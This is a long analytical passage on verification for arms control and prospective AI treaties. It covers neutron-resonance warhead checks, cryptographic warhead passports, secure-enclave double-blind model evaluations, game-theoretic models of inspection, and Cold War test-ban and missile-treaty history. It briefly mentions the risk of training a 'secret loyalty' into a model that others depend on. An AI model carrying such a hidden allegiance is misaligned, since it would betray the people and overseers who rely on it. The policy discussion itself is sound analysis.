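*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) points out a further weakness in the bubble experiment. Fast neutrons pass through different isotopes of an element in much the same way, so a fake made of the wrong isotopes of uranium or plutonium might pass inspection. Slower neutrons are better at telling isotopes apart, because each isotope absorbs them strongly at its own energies. But a full record of the absorbed energies would reveal secrets about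 the warhead.

Kowitt and colleagues, from MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, have built a circuit that never records the neutrons' full energy spectrum. Neutrons leave the source in a short pulse and the faster ones arrive first, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy. The circuit lets signals through only during an agreed time window and shorts the rest to ground. Inspectors measure two windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons and one where neither main uranium isotope absorbs them strongly. A row of small lights shows each count in binary. More uranium-235 in the beam lowers the ratio of the first count to the second.

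The circuit consists of about 500 ordinary centimetre-scale components, such as resistors and transistors, with no software and no chip with hidden logic in the signal path. Either side can X-ray the components, test them on a bench or cut them open. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal from the detector, so the host has most reason to examine those. The two counts might still reveal something about the object's composition, so the host also keeps a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam for both the reference and the test item. Engel and Danagoulian had used the same trick, and it works for the same reason as Alice's buckets.

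In the trial, highly enriched uranium stood in for the genuine item and depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, stood in for the fake. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted. The gap was about six times the measurement uncertainty, a difference that would occur by chance roughly once in a billion trials. Two measurements of the enriched uranium, taken on different days, agreed.

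This is good evidence that the circuit works, though the trial was an easy one. It compared the two extremes of enrichment in thin, simple shapes. Kowitt and colleagues had no plutonium to test and have not tried fakes made of the right material in the wrong shape. They left out data from days when the neutron source was unstable. They acknowledge that somebody could tamper even with simple parts by substituting a doctored component at the factory or in transit. They have not written a procedure for certifying the circuit or dealt with the detector, cables and power supply attached to it.

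They do suggest one safeguard, in which the inspecting side supplies several copies of the instrument and the host takes apart all but two. With ten copies, they put the chance of an undetected substitution at one in 45, but this is the chance that two doctored copies both escape being taken apart. A single doctored copy would escape one time in five, so a host worried about leaks would want many more than ten copies.

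### Proofs about a whole arsenal

A perfect warhead detector would still check only the objects in front of it. To help verify a limit on total warheads, a host could hand over its inventory in sealed form. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describes a system built with Daniil Zhukov that gives every warhead a "passport". Whenever the warhead moves or its status changes, the host adds an entry and sends the other side a "commitment", a string of digits computed from the entry. The string reveals nothing about the entry, but if the host later alters the entry, the two will no longer match. With each update, the host also sends a short zero-knowledge proof that the change obeyed the treaty's rules, for example that the warhead did not go to a forbidden place. From time to time, the other side may challenge the host to reveal particular entries and check them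 against information from other sources.

With such a system, Khrushchev could in principle have proved that his total was within the limit without revealing where any base was. Because each side might distrust the other's mathematics, Perry describes commitments that combine an American standard and a Russian one, and that hold as long as either remains unbroken. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which developed the idea, showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

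However, the proofs verify records, not the warheads themselves. Perry argues that both governments have good reason to keep their real inventories accurate, because mistakes could mean losing track of a bomb, and that foreign intelligence might expose a second, false set of records. That is plausible for the warheads in the database, but McCloy's missiles hidden in the forest would never have been entered, and every proof about the declared ones would still be valid.

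### Programs that both sides can read

The equivalent for computers is a short program that both sides have read. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that people can inspect such code "down to the byte" and prove that it does its job and keeps no data, which they could never do with a human inspector. They couldn't do it with an AI inspector either, because reading a model's parameters does not tell anyone what it will do.

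Harack's example is a 2024 test by OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. An evaluator has test questions it wants to keep secret, and a company has a model it does not want to give away. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that each side published a mock version of its secret so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing either secret. Both sides then read and approved all the code. The secrets went into a trusted execution environment, the program ran, the researcher received the results and the system erased the rest. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, of which the computers needed 71 seconds and people reaching agreement took the rest.

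Harack thinks the same approach "could be applied at scale today". The evidence for this was weaker than it sounds, because the test used stand-ins for both secrets. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. In August 2026, OpenMined conceded in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the earlier test had not protected any real secrets, and announced one that did. Two outside evaluators ran unreleased questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They could not see the model, and Google could not see the questions.

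Real secrets made the code harder to check. A company's code may itself be secret, so Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, would let each side black out portions as long as the hidden lines use only approved operations, none of which can send data out. This proved too much work for Gemini, and the American evaluator accepted that some of Google's code would stay unread. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, so the company under test helped vouch for the test. Businesses can tolerate these compromises, but an arms control treaty would need something stricter.

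In both tests, the AI model was being inspected, like the warhead in its container. Ordinary code controlled what went in and out, and in the American part of the Gemini test, people judged the model's answers.

Harack accepts that commercial protected chips were not designed to keep out a great power and that it might be "foolhardy" to rely on them against the United States or China. For state secrets he proposes the neutral data centre from *Verification for International AI Governance*, which he co-wrote. The host runs its AI computations at home, on hardware that produces commitments to them that the inspecting side can rely on. Later the host brings the data to a very secure data centre that both sides oversee. There the data is checked against the commitments to see whether it is the original, an agreed program checks whether the computations followed the rules, and only the result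 leaves the centre. The inspecting side can also keep its tests secret, so that the host cannot prepare its computations to pass them.

Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research and engineering. It would also have the same gap as the warhead passports, because a computer that neither side has equipped to make commitments leaves nothing to check.

### Questions that have no formula

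Simpler devices and cryptographic proofs would not help much at the vaccine laboratory, where somebody has to judge whether the declared research explains what is in the notebooks. The people who build simple instruments have no full answer to this problem.

They can reply that negotiators don't have to ask such questions. Perry observes that the available tools have shaped past treaties as much as political will has, which is why negotiators limited missiles and bombers rather than warheads. An AI agreement could likewise limit the computation used in a training run rather than the danger posed by the resulting model, because a program can add up only the computation.

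But a simple rule is also easier to get around. Glaser and colleagues point out that when a barrier tests for fixed properties, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass once the two sides have set the thresholds. Comparison with a reference warhead avoids this problem, but only because genuine warheads of the same type are much alike. A suspicious laboratory can't be checked this way because there is no reference laboratory to compare it with.

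The other reply is to have human inspectors handle whatever the instrument cannot resolve. The 1987 treaty took this approach, requiring the host to open the canister after a bad reading. It worked because bad readings were expected to be rare and a glance inside would resolve them. At a laboratory that might be making either vaccines or weapons, somebody has to read the records at every inspection, so human inspectors would see the secrets every time.

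It may be possible to combine AI with simpler programs. A host could use its own AI system to search its records for the purchase orders that account for a suspicious quantity of growth medium, and a short program that both sides had read could then check the sums. Neither side would need to trust the AI, because a wrong answer would fail the check. This works for quantities, but it cannot show what the growth medium was for.

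## The case that the obstacle is political

The designers of AI inspectors and of simpler devices hope that a good enough instrument would answer the intrusiveness objection, but other writers, mostly political scientists, doubt this. They argue that any inspection leaves the host with some exposure and the inspecting side with some doubt. A better instrument can reduce both, but governments still have to decide how much of each to accept.

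### Assurance against advantage

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to build fewer weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, yet two rivals that each build a thousand missiles may end up roughly where they started, only poorer. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a host state could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked, and they want to know why hosts refuse.

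They answer with a mathematical model in which one state may arm in secret while another watches it. A deal survives only if it meets two conditions. One, which they call the transparency requirement, is that the chance of getting caught must be high enough to deter cheating. Detection has to be better when a state could finish its weapons quickly, or when the weapons would greatly change the balance of power. A total ban on nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, since a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any.

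The security requirement is that the inspecting side not learn so much that it would rather attack or out-arm the host than keep the deal. The inspecting side may promise not to use what it learns, but the host cannot enforce that promise.

More access makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. The figures in this table are invented. Keeping the deal is worth 4 to each side. Secret arming is worth 10 to the host if undetected and 0 if detected, so with a 20 percent chance of detection it is worth 8 on average.

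| Access | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of cheating to the host | Value to the inspecting side of exploiting what it learns | Who would break the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 8 | 1 | The host |
| Human visits to declared bases | 50% | 5 | 5 | Both |
| Human visits anywhere | 80% | 2 | 7 | The inspecting side |
| AI inspector anywhere, few leaks | 80% | 2 | 2 | Neither |

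In this example, the host will keep the deal only if the chance of detection is at least 60 percent. Human inspectors with enough access to reach that level would learn enough to tempt their own government to break the deal. Intermediate access doesn't help, and visits to declared bases are the worst choice because both sides would gain by breaking the deal. The actual model runs over many rounds and lets the states bargain over terms, but it also compares the access needed to deter the host with the access that would tempt the inspectors' government.

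States can also do without inspection if satellites and spies catch enough violations. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and in 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspection might reveal that some of its stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level".

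### What the theory implies for AI inspectors

Proponents of AI inspectors hope for the case in the last row of the table, and the theory supports them. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection gave the inspecting side no military advantage, a deal would always be possible in their model, even if detection were imperfect and however tempting it was to cheat. They also suggest a third-party monitor that reveals only whether a state is complying, which "in principle" avoids the trade-off. An AI inspector is meant to be such a monitor. If it reduced exposure, more agreements should become possible. Such an inspector might even have suited the Admiralty, because a verdict that Britain was within its limits would not have shown how far below them it was.

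Both sides would have to trust the monitor. Coe and Vaynman point out that one state may fear it will fail to report violations, while the other fears that its rival will use the monitor to get at its secrets. The United States reportedly used United Nations inspectors in Iraq this way in the 1990s. An AI inspector would need authentication to settle the first fear and certification to settle the second.

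Both a technical device and a political change helped make inspection acceptable under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Early in the talks the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed continuous inspection at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had changed their minds too. According to Coe and Vaynman, they decided that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. The sensor reduced what an inspection would reveal, and Soviet leaders had become less worried about the rest. It is hard to say whether either change would have been enough alone.

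Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns against assuming that new technology always helps. She asks how a technology affects what states can see without the host's help, what they can hide, and whether anyone can demonstrate control over the information it gathers. AI's effects on these could conflict. Better analysis of satellite pictures might make some inspections unnecessary, but it would also find more targets. The strongest argument for an AI inspector is that control over its information could be demonstrated, provided the host can check the machine's memory and outputs for itself.

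### Weapons that resemble ordinary goods

Some weapons are much harder to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares twenty-four military technologies by distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by integration, meaning how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Technologies that are hard to distinguish need closer inspection, and inspecting widely used ones is more dangerous because the inspector sees many other things along the way.

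| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements, some without inspection | Warships: agreements that avoid or restrict inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the biological weapons treaty, which has serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons, which also fall in this zone, went through three rounds between 1978 and 1989 without an agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that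 inspections might in principle settle such questions, but that the disclosures could "create an unacceptable risk".

Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, since the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But governments accepted inspectors there because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would carry out industrial espionage in the nuclear industry, but they did not mention wider military secrets.

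Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors would need to look inside AI systems to tell military ones from civilian ones, and countries will use AI in so many places that these inspections could expose almost anything. Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements on how states behave rather than on what they possess, but the other side would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

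"Insurmountable" is too strong, at least for an AI inspector. How widely the equipment is used matters less if the inspector forgets the unrelated secrets it sees. The failed talks of the 1980s therefore don't show that an AI inspector would fail, since no negotiator then had such a tool to offer. But it would still have to judge what a piece of dual-use equipment was for, and the talks show how hard that would be.

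Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear non-proliferation, missile limits or test bans, and notes that Moscow and Washington told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker argues that, with preparation, secrecy concerns about AI could become as manageable as they were in nuclear arms control. The disagreement is partly about what a treaty would cover. Vaynman and Volpe have military uses of AI in mind, while Baker considers only the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects in large buildings. Baker's preparations include developing private and secure ways to inspect the chips, so the optimism depends on that engineering succeeding.

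### Who decides what is good enough

Even if governments agreed perfectly on an instrument's error rate, each would still have to decide whether to sign. In *The Politics of Verification*, a 1999 history of American debates over nuclear test bans, Nancy Gallagher traced how disputes about verification persist or are provisionally settled as coalitions form within and between states. On this view, "adequate" verification is a political bargain. Physics does not determine, for example, whether missing 10 percent of violations is tolerable.

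*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains Gallagher's argument using a dispute from the test-ban debates about explosions in caves. A bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity shakes the ground less, so distant seismometers may miss it. The effect was real, but its importance depended on the rock, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters emphasised how hard cheating would be and the consequences of getting caught. More seismology could narrow the disagreement, but a senator who wanted no ban at all could always object that a larger cavity might hide a test.

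Coe and Vaynman think this overstates the role of domestic politics. In their account, hawks block treaties because the inspections that would satisfy them are too revealing for the other side to accept, so less revealing inspections should make the hawks easier to satisfy. That may well be true of hawks who sincerely fear cheating, but those who object to the limits themselves would still be opposed. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and AI inspectors might win enough votes from sincere doubters to reach that threshold without any from committed opponents.

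The American think tank NIPP (2026), drawing on the strategist Colin Gray, takes a harsher view. It rejects the idea that a hostile state will limit weapons it considers critical to its goals, and complains that Washington is reluctant to act when it finds a violation. If NIPP is right, a more accurate verdict would change little, because nobody would respond to it. But some rivals have accepted real limits, and an analysis in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a narrower point that is harder to dispute, that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it is worth working out how to enforce one.

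### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that these problems make one another worse. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. He assumes both countries want to avoid surprises. A country that expected its lead to bring lasting dominance would have no reason to join.

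The loop begins when the host fears what its rival could infer from the data it hands over. Even a narrow report, such as a series of statements about chip use, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine that with power consumption, satellite pictures and job advertisements to estimate when the next model is due. The rival can also keep the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

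So the host supplies less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the other country then use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and makes the host more afraid. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it is better both at detecting cheating and at drawing the inferences the host fears. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor "can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

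An AI inspector that answered only yes or no would cut the first link in this loop, or most of it. Suppose it reports on the first day of every month, whether or not any training took place, so that the timing reveals nothing. If the inspecting side already thought it 95 percent likely that the host was complying, a "yes" would give it only about 0.07 bits of information, much less than it could learn from a log of chip use.

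The inspector's answer would still reveal something, as the answer does in the puzzle of the two rich people. If satellites show a huge data centre running at full power and the inspector reports no large training run, the rival learns that the machines are doing something else, perhaps serving customers or analysing intelligence.

Doubt would also shift to the inspection itself. A human inspector can tell a sceptical committee what he saw and why it convinced him. A committee given only a "yes" would ask whether the model had read all the records, whether they were genuine and whether the model was any good. It might ask for the model's reasons, more detailed answers or a search of other sites, and the host would again have secrets to protect.

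This is still an improvement, because the two sides could answer some of these questions without touching the host's secrets. They could build a mock laboratory, plant violations in its records and count how many the inspector finds, which nobody can do at a real weapons site. Daley similarly recommends joint trials of monitoring systems before negotiating positions harden, and tests of proposed evasions under assumptions that both sides accept in advance. He also wants "filterability", his term for the host's ability to check what a system collected, kept and disclosed. He expects such measures to slow the loop rather than break it. A mock laboratory would not help with doubts about hidden laboratories, which only wider searches or outside intelligence could address.

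### Openness instead of better secrecy

If governments choose how much exposure to accept, they could choose to accept far more. On 9 June 1950, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had worked with the Allied atomic bomb project, addressed an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world", with free access to information and free exchange of ideas across borders. Bohr thought that countries could not feel safe from atomic weapons while they hid their work from one another. Since 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, he had urged Western leaders to approach the Soviet Union about it. The Korean War began sixteen days after the letter, and no great power took up the idea.

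In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed a version of this for the United States and China called "total research transparency". The newsletter Planned Obsolescence explains that almost anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code and model designs, would be visible to everyone. The exceptions would be customers' data, a small amount of other sensitive material, and the parameters of the trained models, which even the researchers could not see directly. Outsiders could also run the same experiments as the companies' own staff.

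One reason for the proposal is that openness makes rules easier to enforce. If the two countries banned a dangerous way of training models, anyone could check whether a company was using it. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to race less hard for new methods if their competitors get them immediately. And openness would make it harder for a company or government to train a secret loyalty into a model that others depend on.

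The newsletter's author works at METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, and had recently helped question several AI companies about such risks. METR had to prepare narrow questions obviously connected to a known risk, and the companies could redact their answers. A friend compared this to auditing a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owner "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" An AI inspector with a fixed list of questions would have the same weakness. The rule against revealing unrelated secrets would also stop it from reporting a danger that the negotiators had not thought of.

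The author likes the proposal but expects the world to settle for a more limited system of outside auditors. The full proposal would destroy some of the world's most valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, openness meets the transparency requirement very well, but it meets the security requirement only if the rival can do little harm with what it learns. A rival could use a published list of missile bases to choose targets. Publishing AI research might be less dangerous, since neither country would gain a lasting advantage from methods that both had. But the leading country would have to give up its lead, and it may prefer an inspector that keeps its secrets. Even under the AI Futures Project's plan, model parameters would stay secret, so each side would still need a way to check the other's models without being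 able to copy them.

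## Whether fear of spying is what blocked past agreements

An inspector that keeps secrets is worth building only if fear of spying did much to block earlier agreements. Soviet leaders complained of spying for decades, but a government that doesn't want a treaty, or wants better terms, can make the same complaint. To tell whether fear of spying was the real obstacle, one can look at what governments did when the other side offered to reduce the spying, and at what they did when politics changed but the risk of spying did not.

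### Three inspections or seven

The talks on banning nuclear tests, which began in Geneva in 1958, left unusually full records. A test in the air scatters radioactive dust that other countries can detect from outside. Seismologists of the time often could not tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to some of the unexplained tremors each year. A team would search 200 to 500 square kilometres for traces of an explosion.

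In 1960 the West asked for 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961 and renewed it in December 1962. By April 1963 the West had lowered its demand to seven, according to a letter to Khrushchev from President Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

Seven searches a year could have covered at most 3,500 square kilometres, less than 0.02 percent of the Soviet Union, and only in places where there had been a seismic event. Going from three searches to seven would have added at most 2,000 square kilometres. If the Soviet Union could accept three searches, it is hard to see why fear of espionage would have made it refuse four more.

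The West had also offered precautions. According to Jacobson and Stein's history of the talks, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), the Western draft treaty of August 1962 allowed inspection teams made up entirely of people from nonaligned countries. Soviet delegates still said the West wanted inspection in order to find targets. That December, Kennedy replied to Khrushchev's worry about spying on the way to a site. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), he promised to accept "any reasonable provision" against it. He acknowledged that a tremor might occur near a secret defence installation and thought the two sides could find an arrangement for that too.

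Khrushchev may have been sincere in refusing the neutral inspectors, since he had told the American journalist Walter Lippmann in 1961 that there were no neutral men. The Western powers did not fully trust neutrals either. When the Burmese delegate suggested that the international commission choose which tremors to investigate, they insisted on choosing for themselves. Jacobson and Stein infer that they were counting on their own intelligence to pick the right ones.

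Science did not settle the number of inspections. Arthur Dean, the American delegate, had allowed one inspection for every five unexplained tremors. That gave 12 inspections on the Soviet estimate of 60 tremors and 20 on an American estimate of 100. But many of the American scientists at the 1959 technical talks had concluded that the number was essentially political, as Moscow maintained.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, used a figure of 75 unexplained tremors a year. If one was a secret test and the inspecting side chose sites at random, three visits would have had a 4 percent chance of reaching it and seven visits about 9 percent. Good intelligence would have improved the odds, but even a team in the right place might have found nothing. Studies for an American weapons laboratory had estimated a fairly low chance of recovering radioactive debris.

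A misunderstanding made the bargaining worse. Khrushchev believed Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that the United States might accept two to four inspections. Dean (1963) denied this in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. He said he had first spoken only of a "small" number and, when Kuznetsov pressed him, had said it would be nearer to eight or ten than to two or three. A Soviet official told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, that Wiesner too had said two or three would be enough. Rusk's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records Cousins's account that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy turned down three. The official also told Cousins that Khrushchev needed results to show for his policy of seeking agreements with the West.

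The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of visits and leave the procedures until later. Kennedy and Macmillan would not fix the number until they knew how the visits would work. They suggested a quota spread over several years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, put the Western offer at about 30 visits in seven years, a little over four a year. By then the two sides seemed to be haggling over terms much more than arguing about espionage.

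### A machine instead of men

In September 1962, British scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings between Eastern and Western scientists, suggested sealed automatic seismic stations with no staff. Newspapers called them "black boxes". They were a distant precursor of the AI inspector, since they would sit on the host's territory and record only data relevant to the treaty.

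Khrushchev took up the idea within weeks. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), he called it "a sort of mechanical control without men" and offered to have two or three such stations on Soviet soil, in the areas with the most earthquakes. Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that his scientists would need many more stations and a modest number of human inspections.

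Wiesner had given Kennedy the technical reasons in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. A network of 100 boxes might cut the unexplained tremors from 75 a year to about 20, but adding more would not reduce the number much further, because some natural tremors look just like explosions. Six to ten well-placed boxes might achieve about half the improvement of the full 100.

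On these figures, the boxes could have replaced many visits. With 20 unexplained tremors, three random visits would have had a 15 percent chance of reaching a secret test, compared with about 9 percent for seven visits among 75 tremors. But Wiesner's estimate was a best guess based on little data about Soviet earthquakes, and Khrushchev was offering three boxes rather than 100.

Wiesner also worried about authentication. He thought engineers could almost certainly make a tamper-proof box, but the Soviet Union might install it so that an explosion looked like an earthquake, so somebody would have to inspect the boxes. If one in ten of the 100 boxes were rigged, visiting ten at random in the first year would have about two chances in three of finding a rigged one. Checking all 100 would have required more visits than the boxes were supposed to replace, although at fixed places that the Soviet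 side had chosen.

In 1959 the American delegate in Geneva argued that only an international staff could guarantee that instruments gave true readings, while a panel of American scientists was recommending large numbers of unmanned stations. Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, exploited the contradiction.

Khrushchev did bargain over the automatic stations. In December 1962 he proposed three sites, and Kennedy complained that all of them lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. In January Khrushchev agreed to move two. By April, Kennedy and Macmillan thought the remaining gap on the stations was "fairly narrow".

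Khrushchev's willingness to have a seismometer near an earthquake zone is the best historical evidence that a host may accept a machine where it objects to people. But the other side may not accept the machine as a replacement, and the West did not. In Hansard (1962), the record of the British parliament, a minister said the seismometers could not identify every tremor and so could not remove the need for some inspection. The comparison with AI is also limited because a seismometer has no access to secret files. Khrushchev's willingness to accept one shows little about whether he would have let a machine read his missile records.

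### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev received the American and British negotiators in the Kremlin and withdrew the offer of human inspections. Harriman, the American negotiator, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev would not accept even one, though he still agreed to the black boxes. When Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to use inspection for espionage, Khrushchev compared this to a cat's promise to eat the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping somebody in the room with the cat, and Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

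Later in the same meeting he offered to admit Western inspectors to Soviet railway junctions, airfields, ports and major roads, to guard against a surprise attack, if Soviet inspectors could visit similar places in the West. When Harriman asked about missile bases, he refused, saying that missiles stayed in one place and so could not be massed for an attack. A leader who objected to all foreign observers would hardly have offered to let them into airfields. The offer suggests that he was mainly protecting his missiles, or that he would accept inspection when it served a Soviet purpose.

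The American government was not united behind a complete ban either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) records that the previous month the heads of the armed services had called a complete ban incompatible with national security if it lacked adequate on-site verification and did not allow tests too small to detect. A treaty with seven inspections would have met only part of their objection, and Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve it.

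So the negotiators banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where neither side was asking for inspectors, and left out underground tests. They initialled the treaty on 25 July, ten days after Khrushchev withdrew his offer. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty quickly because of his quarrel with China. According to a telegram quoted by the State Department, Harriman expected him to isolate China by getting as many countries as possible to sign.

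Inspection therefore affected what the treaty covered. But the final dispute was over a handful of visits, and a government that badly wanted a complete ban could have given way. In September 1962, the Mexican delegate, Luis Padilla Nervo, had told the conference in Geneva that inspection was only the apparent cause of the deadlock. He attributed the deadlock to domestic politics, prestige, suspicion and "the tempting dream" of some military advantage from further tests.

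### The missiles Khrushchev did not have

Fear of exposure mattered much more with missiles. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American politicians spoke of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Some American forecasts gave the Soviet Union as many as 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, American intelligence estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers able to reach the United States. Even that was too high, as historians usually count four launchers at Plesetsk, the one operational base, and a couple more at the test range in Kazakhstan.

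Suppose a treaty had allowed each country 200 launchers. A human inspector or a neutral counting team would have exposed the bluff on the first day, but an AI inspector that reported only whether a country had more than 200 would have preserved it by keeping the actual count secret.

| Launchers the host really has | What a full count reveals | Answer to "No more than 200?" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Yes |
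| 60 | 60 | Yes |
| 180 | 180 | Yes |
| 240 | 240 | No |

The answer would still have helped Washington by ruling out the most alarming forecasts. Because it gave no locations, it would have concealed the bases as well as the weakness that Thompson suspected.

The protection depends on the threshold. If the limit were ten launchers, a "yes" would reveal nearly as much as a count. A 30 percent cut would be harder to check, because the inspector would need the original total at its second visit and so could not erase everything after the first. The host might keep the first total in sealed form, as with the warhead passports, so the inspector could compare the two figures without showing either to anyone.

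The United States and the Soviet Union probably would not both have signed such a treaty in 1961. The United States was planning to build many hundreds of missiles and had little reason to stop at 200 once it knew that it was ahead. Khrushchev's secret was also losing its value. Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, publicly announced American superiority in October 1961, and State Department records show that Thompson told Khrushchev in July 1962 that secrecy was a "wasting asset". Thompson also argued that secrecy hurt the Soviet Union, because American officers who could not see its forces prepared for threats that might not exist. A "yes" on the limit of 200 missiles would have let them prepare for that number instead.

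The example shows that the secrecy problem was real and that a narrower answer would have solved it, but not that solving it would have produced a treaty.

### What changed in the 1980s

Richard Shearer, an American air force colonel, shared the view of most Western officers at the time that the Soviet Union was hostile to inspection. In *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (1984), he considered this hostility so settled that he looked for a strategy that would benefit the United States even if Moscow never gave way. He proposed steps for "educating and acclimating the Soviets", including letting Soviet inspectors visit American sites without demanding the same in return.

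Two years later the Soviet Union gave way and agreed to on-site inspection. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, head of the Soviet general staff, announced the decision in August 1986 in Stockholm, where 35 states were negotiating about military exercises in Europe. Under the September agreement, a state that suspected an undeclared exercise could send inspectors by land or air. The host had no right to refuse and had to let them in within 36 hours of the request. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, the same number Khrushchev had offered and withdrawn.

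These inspectors were ordinary officers with maps, binoculars and cameras. That same summer the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet leadership had changed, though no inspection device had made the visits safer for Soviet secrets. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and he was ready to overrule officers who objected.

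The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles then went much further, allowing inspections of declared bases and stationing inspectors permanently outside one missile factory in each country. The neutron detector and the factory sensor helped settle the details, but the Soviet government had already accepted inspectors in principle at Stockholm. That earlier acceptance is the clearest evidence against the view that a lack of discreet technology was the main obstacle.

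American conduct in the same talks suggests the opposite. The United States probably expected the Soviet Union to refuse its demand for inspections anywhere at any time. When Soviet negotiators said they could agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies began to think about Soviet inspectors visiting their own sites, and in August 1987 the United States dropped the demand. Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, admitted that verification was more complicated than it had seemed before his colleagues considered applying it to themselves.

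The American government by then wanted the treaty, and it had spent 40 years telling the Soviet Union that honest countries had nothing to fear from inspection. Its retreat is therefore good evidence that fear of exposure was more than a Soviet excuse. The treaty went ahead, but it allowed inspections only at listed sites. A machine that could visit an aircraft factory and report only whether it contained a banned missile might have let both sides keep the broader right to inspect.

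### When the inspectors' governments did spy

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent a special commission to Iraq to find and destroy its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying for the United States, and the accusation was partly true. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the commission's monitoring system for about three years. The system used radio relays to send pictures from cameras at suspect factories to Baghdad. American technicians had built antennas into the relays to pick up Iraqi military communications without the commission's knowledge.

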